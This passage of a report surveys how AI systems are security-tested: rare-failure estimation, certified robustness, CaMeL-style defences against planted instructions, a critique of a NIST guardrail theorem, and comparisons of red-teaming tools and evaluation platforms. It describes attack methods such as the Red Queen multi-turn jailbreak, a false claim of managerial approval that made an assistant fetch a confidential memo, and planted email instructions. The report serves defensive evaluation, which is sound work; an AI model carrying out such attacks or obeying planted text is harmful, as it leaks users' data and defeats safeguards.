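If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the real model gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average of these counts over all the answers estimates the real model's failure rate. The method could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

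Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model for the same purpose and estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over the events tested. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. But most of the events were the appearance of a particular word piece, chosen because its true probability could be calculated, and the models had at most 2.6 billion parameters.

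Both methods need access to the model's parameters, and both can miss a route to failure. If the altered copy never takes that route, the estimate leaves it out, and the omission may not be visible in the data. Methods that search for rare inputs have a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that they often find no input that produces the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid an altered copy by sampling only from the original model and spending more of the effort on partial answers that seem likely to end in failure.

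In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in closed models by breaking it into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces an answer above a certain length, and one in ten of those answers exceeds a greater length, the probability of exceeding the greater length is one in a hundred. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, which could slow a service down. But they generated the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

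These methods suit accidents and attackers who send many messages without learning from the replies. None of them gives an upper limit on what someone can achieve by searching for a weakness.

### Certificates against small changes

Image recognition has a method that does cover every possible attack within a limit. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version of randomised smoothing in 2019. It works as follows:

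1. Make many thousands of copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the model classify all the copies, and take the most frequent answer as the result.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit pA on the probability of the most frequent answer and an upper limit pB on that of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius within which the result cannot change:

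R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap too much for the result of the vote to change.

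No attack smaller than R can change the answer, even one that nobody has thought of. The only statistical doubt comes from estimating pA and pB, and using more copies reduces it. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original model's answer on a single image. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. More noise can increase the radius but makes the images harder to recognise.

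The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of 0.64, the certified radius, alters each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps if it is spread evenly. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5 has a size of 43, almost seventy times the certified radius. So even for images, the certificate covers invisible changes but not the altered stop sign.

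The size of a change to a text is a poor guide to its effect. Removing "not" from "do not send the contract" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Models can also respond very differently to requests with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Testers could check the higher estimate by repeating the request, but the lower one is too small to check this way.

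Some researchers have certified text against narrower changes. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues described a method that deletes words from the end of a request one at a time and runs a filter on each shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request on its own, an attacker cannot hide it by adding text to the end, up to a fixed length. But the attacker can still reword the request so that the filter does not recognise it.

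### Limiting what planted text can cause

A developer can build the software around a model so that hostile text cannot cause certain actions, even if the model follows it. This does not require proving that the model will resist the text. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work between two models and an ordinary program.

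The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second model extracts information from the outside content but cannot use tools. The ordinary program carries out the steps, records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks every action against fixed rules.

If the user of the email assistant asks for a summary of the day's mail, the first model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. The program contains no step that sends anything. A planted instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot send mail, so the attacker cannot get the contract sent out, however many messages they try. This gives stronger assurance that the company's requirement is met than any number of failed attacks would.

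The guarantee weakens when an action depends on outside content. If the user says "send Anna the file she asks for", the file name has to come from Anna's message, and an attacker who can forge that message can choose the file. CaMeL then relies on rules that somebody has to write, for example that contracts may go only to certain people, and the guarantee depends on how good those rules are.

According to the revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. CaMeL's design makes some of the lost tasks impossible, because the user asks the agent to do whatever a message says, and the first model cannot plan steps it is not allowed to read. A system that averages 77 percent may therefore fail completely on the kind of task a particular company needs.

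Later designs try to restore some of this flexibility. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2025, lets the agent choose each step as it goes along. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public, hides untrusted text from the planning model, and blocks actions that its rules do not allow for data with those labels. The guarantee still depends on the labels and rules being correct.

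Several kinds of damage remain possible in such systems. Planted text can make a summary false, because the second model still reads it. Data can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program opens an outside web page once for each employee on a secret list, the page's owner can count the visits and learn how many employees are on the list. The ordinary program may also contain faults, but engineers can look for these with conventional tests and code reviews, which work much better on a few thousand lines of fixed rules than on a language model.

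Besides measuring the attack success rate, anyone testing such a design should therefore check that no action can bypass the rules, that the labels survive every step, and that the rules express what the company wants to prevent. Attacks on the model are still useful for measuring damage that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as false summaries.

### What NIST's proof shows

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a NIST paper published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, contains a theorem that seems to limit what testing can show about a system's security. In its June announcement, NIST presented the result as proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt.

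The theorem itself is narrower. It concerns a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. For every such checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can never confirm. In the preprint of December 2025, Vassilev adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

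1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for some forbidden prompt x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Now write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
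4. This program consists of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever output x, it would be a short program that outputs x, and the statement it had just confirmed would be false. So it never finds a proof, although the statement is true for some x.

The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about how far a program can compress the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would let it through. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", and the program in step 3 has to be able to list them. The theorem applies even to a guardrail whose single finite rule is to refuse every prompt, yet no prompt gets past that guardrail. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore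 does not follow from the theorem alone.

The argument also assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can output all the forbidden prompts, so the statement about x is false for every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because no checker can confirm a false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that no checker can confirm.

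If prompts have a maximum length, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle. Nobody could write it down or test it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens. This practical point, which Vassilev also makes, is a good reason to doubt that any test could be complete, and it does not depend on Gödel's logic.

Even a theorem that proved everything in NIST's summary would rule out only absolute claims of security. It would establish that some successful prompt exists, but not how rare it is, how hard it is to find or what damage it can do. The company needs an assistant that does not send contracts to strangers, even if it fails to recognise some hostile messages, and a fixed rule on outgoing mail can ensure this without judging the messages. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) draws the same distinction: a system cannot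 always judge its own outputs correctly, but its designers can route every action through a boundary whose checks always give a definite answer.

NIST uses the theorem to argue for constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The advice is sound, but the theorem adds little support for it, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite and the theorem still applies. The better reasons are practical: adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences that researchers retested, attackers' tools keep improving, and an attacker can wait until a one-off test is over.

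In Singh's experiments, a monitor that continually checked a system and could withdraw its permission to operate reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Part of the reduction came from the agent carrying out fewer tasks. Vassilev wants continuous updating to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which testers can check by measuring the effort an attack takes.

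## What do the testing tools cover, and do they agree?

Testing a system again after every update takes software, because nobody can send and judge thousands of hostile messages by hand. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, compared four testing tools and found the same basic design in each: one part supplies attacks and another judges the answers. A complete tool has a few more parts, and developers name them differently:

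| Part | What it does | Name in garak | Name in AVISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Sends messages to the system and collects the replies | Generator | Connector |
| Attack source | Supplies hostile messages from a list or a language model | Probe | Security evaluation test |
| Conversation driver | Chooses the next message after each reply | Part of some probes | Adversarial language model |
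| Judge | Decides whether a reply shows a failure | Detector | Evaluator |
| Log and report | Stores the messages and verdicts and calculates rates | Evaluator and report file | Report generator |

### One run from start to finish

Suppose the company points garak at its email assistant. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* and garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* describe the steps:

1. The tester writes a short file that describes how to reach the assistant over the web, and selects probes, for example those for prompt injection.
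2. garak loads each probe and looks up the detectors recommended for it.
3. The probe wraps each hostile message in a record called an attempt. An optional component can first paraphrase, encode or translate the message.
4. The generator sends the message, by default five times, and adds the replies to the record.
5. The detector checks each reply for signs of failure, and garak logs the verdicts.
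6. The evaluator adds them up. A probe with 40 messages produces 200 replies. If six of them fail, garak marks the probe as failed, shows 194/200 and gives a failure rate of 3 percent. A separate log lists the six.

The report file holds the settings, prompts, replies and verdicts, so an auditor can judge the replies again without repeating the attack. Erez and colleagues' study of garak's judges shows why this is useful.

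This run tests the assistant as if it were only a chatbot. The hostile messages arrive as if the user had typed them, and the detector checks only the assistant's replies. To reproduce the outsider's attack, the tester has to write a connector that puts a message in the mailbox and then starts the user's task. The judge must also search the outgoing mail.

### The main tools

Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a toolkit with a scanner, a graphical interface and components for building attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) identifies the skill needed to combine those components as a barrier to using the toolkit. Promptfoo generates attacks from a configuration file. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for testing models and agents. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) comes from research on predictive models. NIST's Dioptra provides a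 controlled environment for experiments.

| Tool and date of description | Owner | Attacks covered | Turns | Agents | Judge | Repeating a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0, late 2026 | NVIDIA | Jailbreaks, injection, leakage and others | Single and multi | Some probes | Mostly rules, some models | Full log; scores comparable only within one version and configuration |
| PyRIT 1.2.1, late 2026 | Microsoft | Jailbreaks, injection, attacks the user builds | Single and multi | Through connectors to whole applications | Mostly language models | Saved scans; live attacks vary |
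| Promptfoo 0.122.2, November 2026 | Promptfoo; OpenAI announced its purchase in March 2026 | Jailbreaks, injection, leakage, tool misuse | Single and multi | Yes | Automated grading | Saved test file; generated attacks vary |
| Inspect, undated | UK AI Security Institute | Set by each test | Single and multi | Yes | Set by each test | Version numbers show which scores are comparable |
| ART, April 2026 | Linux Foundation project begun at IBM | Misleading input, poisoning, model theft, data leakage | No conversation | No | Comparison with known answers | Possible with fixed data, model and random settings |
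| Dioptra, 2024 | NIST | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user | Set by the user | Designed to record experiments |
| AVISE 0.2.1, April 2026 | University of Oulu | One published jailbreak test | Multi | Not yet | Small language model; rules possible | Settings and reports are public |

Another laboratory can use a saved configuration to repeat the procedure, but it may not get the same result. If a language model writes the attacks, the second run uses different messages, and the system under test may also answer differently.

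### AVISE and its multi-turn test

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a framework for building tests. Each type of target has a pipeline with four phases: prepare, attack, judge and report. To add a test, a developer fills in these phases, which pass data to each other in fixed formats. An execution engine runs the test, and a connector communicates with the target.

The AVISE demonstration automates Red Queen, an attack in which the user claims to suspect somebody else of planning a crime and asks for help preventing it. It uses 25 of the original study's 560 conversations, and the 25 cover six kinds of crime.

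Fixed scripts work badly here because the next scripted message may not fit the target's reply. AVISE therefore uses a small language model, Ministral 3 with 3 billion parameters, to adapt each message after the first. The same model, given different instructions, judges the target's final answer. Lempinen and colleagues ran the 25 conversations on nine open models, with and without this adaptation, and checked all 450 verdicts by hand.

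In the table, "Real" counts every success people found, including those the judge missed.

| Model | True positives, driver on | False positives, driver on | Real, driver on | True positives, driver off | False positives, driver off | Real, driver off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
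| Ministral 3 14B | 21 | 0 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 15 | 2 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All nine | 101 | 12 | 108 | 16 | 44 | 19 |

The driver raised the attack success rate from 8 to 48 percent according to human reviewers, but only from 27 to 50 percent according to the judge. For Qwen 3.5 and both Nemotron models, the reviewers found more successes with the driver on, while the judge reported fewer. A tester who trusted the judge would have wrongly concluded that the driver weakened the attack on these models.

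With the driver, the judge was right on 92 percent of the conversations and had a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Without it, those figures were 79 percent and 21 percent. Lempinen and colleagues attribute this to conversations that had drifted off course. Some answers were ambiguous because they explained how to detect a crime, which is hard to tell apart from explaining how to commit one.

The ranking of the models is less certain than these differences. With only 25 conversations per model, a count of 17 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 83 percent, and AVISE's report recommends at least 100 runs. Lempinen and colleagues cut off answers at 768 tokens for all but the Qwen models. They made this exception because Qwen 3.5 had used up that limit on reasoning. The Nemotron models can also reason before answering, so some of their apparent resistance may come from answers that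 were cut off.

### Different tools on the same systems

In 2024 Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval (from Meta) and Giskard (from the company of that name) on four models. The tools reported these success rates for jailbreaks:

| Tool | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
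| Giskard | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o was the most resistant model in Giskard's tests, and Llama 3 was the most resistant in the other three tools' tests. Each tool used its own attacks and its own judge, so the table cannot show whether a difference in results came from the attacks or the judge. The judges' error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37 percent.

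In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the second problem by checking every attack themselves. They defined 46 attack goals for ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, a banking assistant and a coding agent. For each goal, a program checks the records for actual damage, such as a secret in an outgoing message. The researchers restored the application to its starting state before each run.

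They tested PyRIT 1.1.0, Promptfoo 0.122.2, Dreadnode 2.0.46 and DeepTeam 1.0.9, three times on each goal:

| Tool | Successful runs of 138 | Goals reached at least once, of 46 | Goals missed that another tool reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 14 | 4 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 12 | 6 |

Together the four tools reached 18 goals. All four reached 12 of these, only two tools reached each of another two, and only one tool reached each of the remaining four. These differences are weak evidence that the tools have different strengths. Each of the last four goals was reached in just one of 12 runs, and the same pattern would appear if all the tools had an equal, small chance of success. The two goals reached by two tools were each reached in four runs. If four successes were spread at random among 12 runs, they would all come from just two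 tools 18 percent of the time.

Promptfoo failed all three times to obtain a confidential memo in the main experiment, but it succeeded in one of the paper's case studies, which used the same scenario. After a refusal, it claimed that a project lead had approved the request. The assistant accepted this claim and fetched the memo from another agent. A buyer who saw only the main results could have wrongly concluded that Promptfoo was unable to find this weakness.

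No tool reached the other 28 goals, although the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are no longer leading models. These failed attacks are weak evidence that the applications are secure. All the tools used GPT models to write their attacks, so they may miss the same weaknesses. When the attack had to arrive through outside content, each run allowed only one planted message. In one run, the banking assistant chose the attacker as payee and asked the user to confirm, but the test ended because the simulated user never replied.

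Running several tools takes little money or time. At the published prices of GPT-4.1 mini, the tokens PyRIT used in an average run would cost at most about two cents. One pass over all 46 goals with all four tools would take under six hours, not counting the time to reset the applications. PyRIT and Dreadnode together reached 17 of the 18 goals, though some of the gain over either tool alone may come from making six attempts instead of three.

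### Scanners that read files

Some scanners only inspect files, without running attacks. People often use them on skills, which are packages of instructions and code that can be added to an agent. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 skills in a public registry. Of these, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 were flagged by all three. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), agreement between any two scanners ranged from 0.045 to 0.082, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

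The scanners often disagree because they look for different things. In the second study, VirusTotal, which combines antivirus programs, flagged 73 percent of the skills that the registry classed as malicious, while the scanner SkillSpector flagged only 7 percent. But SkillSpector raised warnings on 75 percent of the skills classed as suspicious. Users therefore need to know which kind of danger each scanner covers.

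Adding a scanner may also reveal no additional threats. *Beyond F1* (2026) compares three scanners for malicious model files, and Fickling found no threat that ModelAudit or ModelScan had missed. ModelAudit flagged all 68 groups of files that ModelScan failed to finish scanning, of which 48 were malicious and 20 were harmless. Scanners that examine the same features can miss the same threats, as *Skill or Threat?* (2026) concludes, so three clean reports may give buyers little more assurance than one.

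### What happens when a tool changes

garak had new releases in May, August and September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, and has since reached version 0.18.0. New versions can add attacks or change the judges, and either can move the score of a system that has not changed.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains a third cause. To calculate an overall score, garak grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5. It takes the lower of two grades, one for the share of attacks resisted and one for how that share compares with a set of reference models. When the developers replace the reference models with better ones, an unchanged system can drop a grade.

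garak then takes the harmonic mean of the grades, which gives low values extra weight, separately for the most important probes and a second tier. The first tier counts double. Grades of 5, 5 and 1 in the first tier and 4 and 4 in the second give an overall score of 2.8, although the average grade is 3.8. The developers warn that no garak score is stable over time and that newer versions will usually give worse ones. They provide a checksum that reveals when two runs are not comparable, and they advise against ever using the score in place of the full report.

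Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a simpler safeguard, which is to give each test a version such as 3-A. Scores stay comparable when only the letter changes, but testers have to rerun older models when the number changes.

Neither Brokman and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues ran two versions of one tool on the same system, so their results do not show how much upgrading a tool changes a score by itself. For ordinary ability tests, IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports differences of up to 20 percentage points when different software runs nominally the same test, which gives an idea of how large the effect could be.

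### What the tools leave out

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that in 2025 the Dutch research institute TNO described a lack of openly accessible tools for assessing AI security. There are now many tools, but their coverage is uneven.

Poisoned training data is the clearest gap. ART can simulate poisoning, but it has a limited focus on language. garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and AVISE test a finished system through its inputs, so they would find a backdoor only if an input happened to contain its trigger. Scanners for model files do not solve this, because they look for malicious code and a learned backdoor consists of ordinary parameters. The tools are better at testing attacks that corrupt what an agent stores. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four tools planted false information in a company's knowledge base in at least two of three runs, though none managed to corrupt the coding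 agent's memory.

The tools partly cover data leakage. garak has probes that test whether a model repeats training text or reveals its system instructions, the hidden text a developer uses to configure it. These probes can show that a model leaks something, but they do not estimate what share of the company's 10,000 old emails an attacker could identify as training data. That estimate requires emails known to be in the training data, comparable emails known not to be in it, and usually reference models.

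PyRIT and garak can both test whole deployed applications, and PyRIT can reach them over the web or by operating a browser. But Zhou and colleagues still had to write an adapter for each tool, prepare the starting data, simulate outside services and program a check for every goal. A company testing its own email assistant would have to do most of this work again.

For languages other than English, the tools fall short mainly in judging answers. Brokman and colleagues found no support for other languages in garak in 2024, but it can now translate its prompts. A translated attack still needs a judge that can interpret the answer, and a rule that searches for English refusals will miss a Finnish one. This gap matters because safeguards are often fragile against multilingual attacks, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

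### When the tester also sells the product

NVIDIA owns garak and also publishes language models and NeMo Guardrails, a defence that garak can test. Microsoft maintains PyRIT and also sells AI services. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI promised to continue the open-source version.

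A tool's owner can benefit from its results without falsifying them. If the owner's developers use the tool every day, they will fix the failures it finds, and their products will then do better on it than on attacks from elsewhere. A company that sells a defence benefits when a testing tool happens to use attacks that the defence stops. Even a specialist company with no model to sell has an interest in the results. Giskard's *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic & multi-turn Red Teaming* contrasts the nine fixed detectors in its free scanner with the adaptive attacks in the paid version. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) includes a comparison table in which its own tool has the widest coverage.

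Owners also have good reasons to build these tools, since they know their systems best and can pay for the upkeep. Outsiders can inspect the attacks and judges when the code is open, but they can't tell from it whether a developer trained a model on them.

Zhou and colleagues' results provide a small check on whether Promptfoo favours OpenAI, its buyer. Eight of the ten applications ran on an OpenAI model, and there Promptfoo succeeded in 32 of 105 runs, compared with 30 each for PyRIT and Dreadnode and 26 for DeepTeam. So it was not noticeably less effective than the other tools against its buyer's model, though that model is old and OpenAI has little reason to protect it. A company comparing suppliers can limit the risk of bias by choosing a tool that none of them owns, or by running one from each side and checking the reported successes itself.

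## What does a shared evaluation platform need?

If two suppliers of email assistants each test their own product with the same tool, one may get a better score only because it gave its assistant fewer permissions or chose documents that were harder to steal. A shared platform adds five things to the tool:

| What a platform adds | What it means for email assistants |
|---|---|
| Common rules | Every product gets the same mailbox, permissions and number of attacks |
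| Withheld test data | Suppliers do not see the hostile messages beforehand |
| Equal access | Testers see the same logs and settings for every product |
| Independent scoring | A judge that no supplier controls decides whether a contract leaked |
| Records | Outsiders can later check the messages, replies and verdicts |

The rules also have to cover repeated entries. Suppose a supplier enters ten equally secure versions of its assistant, the platform attacks each one 200 times, and the attacks' true success rate is 5 percent. The best of the ten will score just under 3 percent on average, by luck alone. A supplier allowed to advertise only its best score can therefore make its product look almost twice as secure as it is, unless the platform publishes every entry.

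### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) platform in July 2026. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute a task and an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how those models compare with others. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

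NIST keeps the test data in a closed environment so that developers cannot train on it, but publishes the metrics and a plan for each test. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST will post the results of every submitted system and name the organisation that submitted it. This makes a poor score hard to hide, although a developer that expects one can choose not to submit a system.

Security is not among AITE's subjects so far. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the programme as focused on safety, but its three tests ask models to interpret images, and none involves an attacker. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one unnamed example model:

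| Subject | Task | Items | Score, with 95% interval (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | Say whether a measurement shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

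The name suggests that the average error rate is the mean of the model's two error rates. If so, tossing a coin would score 0.5, and the example model did worse than chance on the genome test. NIST's *FAQs* warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

AITE could run some security tests with little change. For example, a data provider could contribute a set of hostile and harmless emails for models to tell apart, since each email has a right answer. Testing the email assistant itself would be harder, because the test needs a mailbox, working tools and an attacker who adapts to each product, whereas AITE gives every model the same items. NIST does have experience with withheld security tests from TrojAI, the programme that tested backdoor detectors.

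### A benchmark, a competition and a government tester

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a partly open jailbreak benchmark. It tests each system twice, first with plain requests that the system should refuse and then with attacks added. The 1,200 plain requests for text systems come from a public MLCommons dataset, but the attacks are secret. MLCommons calls the drop in the share of acceptable answers the resilience gap. In version 0.5, the gap averaged 19.8 percentage points across 39 text systems, and 35 of them got a lower grade under attack. The test is in English and uses only single messages. MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

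Readers should interpret the gap alongside the two scores used to calculate it. A system whose share of acceptable answers falls from 40 to 35 percent under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 95 to 80 percent, but the second system gives more acceptable answers both with and without attacks.

Another problem is the judge, which passes 17.1 percent of bad answers and flags 29.7 percent of acceptable ones. MLCommons itself considers it too inaccurate for high-stakes decisions. These error rates cannot hold for all answers, because the judge would then flag at least 29.7 percent of every system's answers. Without attacks, three systems received a grade of Very Good, which on the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* means that the judge flagged at most 7.7 percent of their answers. Applying the rates to all answers anyway would give a true average gap of about 37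 points, which is the measured gap divided by 0.829 − 0.297 = 0.532. Correcting the gap properly would take separate error rates for plain and attacked requests.

Gray Swan's public competitions are live arenas, where the organisers choose the models and scenarios and participants invent the attacks during the contest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing service, has tested leading systems since November 2023. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts the total at 30 models in two years. Unlike at NIST, developers do not simply join a queue. AISI said in 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and that a state body can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack. The think tank CEPA reports that AISI was the only non-American body with access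 to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos when the company considered the model too dangerous to release.

| Platform | Source of the test material | Tests of security | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITE | Data providers' unpublished datasets | None yet | Scores of named models, with uncertainty |
| MLCommons | Public requests with secret attacks | Jailbreaks | Grades without the systems' names |
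| Gray Swan competitions | Participants, during the contest | Jailbreaks and planted instructions | Success rates of named models |
| AISI | Its own testers and test environments | Safeguards, alongside hacking skill and other abilities | Reports on selected tests |

The company could not use any of the four to decide which email assistant to buy. The competitions come closest because they test attacks on agents, but their scenarios and permissions differ from the company's.

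### Published or withheld tests

Outsiders can find faults in a published test, as researchers did with AgentDojo, but developers can tune their products to it. Withholding the test makes this harder, though outsiders then have to trust that the attacks are realistic and the scoring is correct.

A platform can compare a product's results on published and withheld tests. Suppose it collects 1,000 hostile emails, publishes a random half and withholds the rest. If an assistant obeys 2 percent of the published emails and 12 percent of the withheld ones, the difference is far too large to be chance. The supplier has probably fitted the product to the published half, and a buyer should use the 12 percent figure. When the platform replaces the withheld emails, it can publish the old ones so that others can look for mistakes. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld set before the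 test, so that anyone can confirm afterwards that nobody changed the set.

Withheld data can leak during the test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, they receive every hostile message, and only a contract stops the developer from keeping a copy. The platform can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer has to trust the platform with the model. Scores also leak information, as they did in TrojAI, so a platform has to limit how often each developer may take the test.

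A platform can keep its test items secret and still disclose its method. A reader of an AITE score can find out what the task was and how NIST scored it. The White House, by contrast, still keeps its method for testing hacking skill secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents even after reaching an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

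### Comparing rounds of a live contest

Live attackers keep a test from becoming outdated, but the people, tools and scenarios change each round, which makes results hard to compare. Organisers can help account for these changes by entering the same older product in each round. Suppose attacks on assistant A succeed 3 percent of the time in spring and attacks on assistant B succeed 4 percent of the time in autumn, while the success rate against the older product rises from 4 to 8 percent. The autumn attackers were probably stronger. A's rate was three quarters of the older product's and B's was half, so B may be more secure than A despite its higher rate.

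That comparison assumes that participants put similar effort into every product, which they don't if they can choose their targets. Attackers may also have learned the old product's weaknesses between the rounds, which would raise its rate even if they were no more skilled. Organisers can make effort more even by assigning participants to products at random and giving each product equal time. To address the learning between rounds, they can add a fixed set of withheld attacks to every round.

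### What an outside tester can find

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They are concerned with what models can do, such as help with weapons, but the same distinctions matter when testing security. For the email assistant, each kind of access would reveal something different:

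| Access | What the tester can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether an attack on the whole product works | Why the other attacks failed |
| Queries and logs | Whether the message reached the model, and which actions the model tried | Whether the model would hold without its filters |
| Defences switched off | How much of the protection comes from the filters | Weaknesses that no attempted message brings out |
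| Weights | Probabilities of rare answers, effects of retraining, some traces of backdoors | Faults in the mail server and permissions, unless the tester has those too |

Suppose two assistants each leak a contract in 1 of 200 attempts. With their filters off, the first leaks it in 60 of 200 attempts and the second in 2 of 200. A tester who can only send queries would rate the two equally secure. But anyone who gets around the first assistant's filters could extract the contract in nearly a third of attempts.

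Extra access helps only if the tester has the time and skill to use it. The attacks on Tulu 3 showed that a white-box attack can be weaker than one that needs only queries. Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-governmental tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they describe more than 20 working days as the long end of the range. In a few days, testers can run prepared attacks but have little chance to study the defences and design new attacks.

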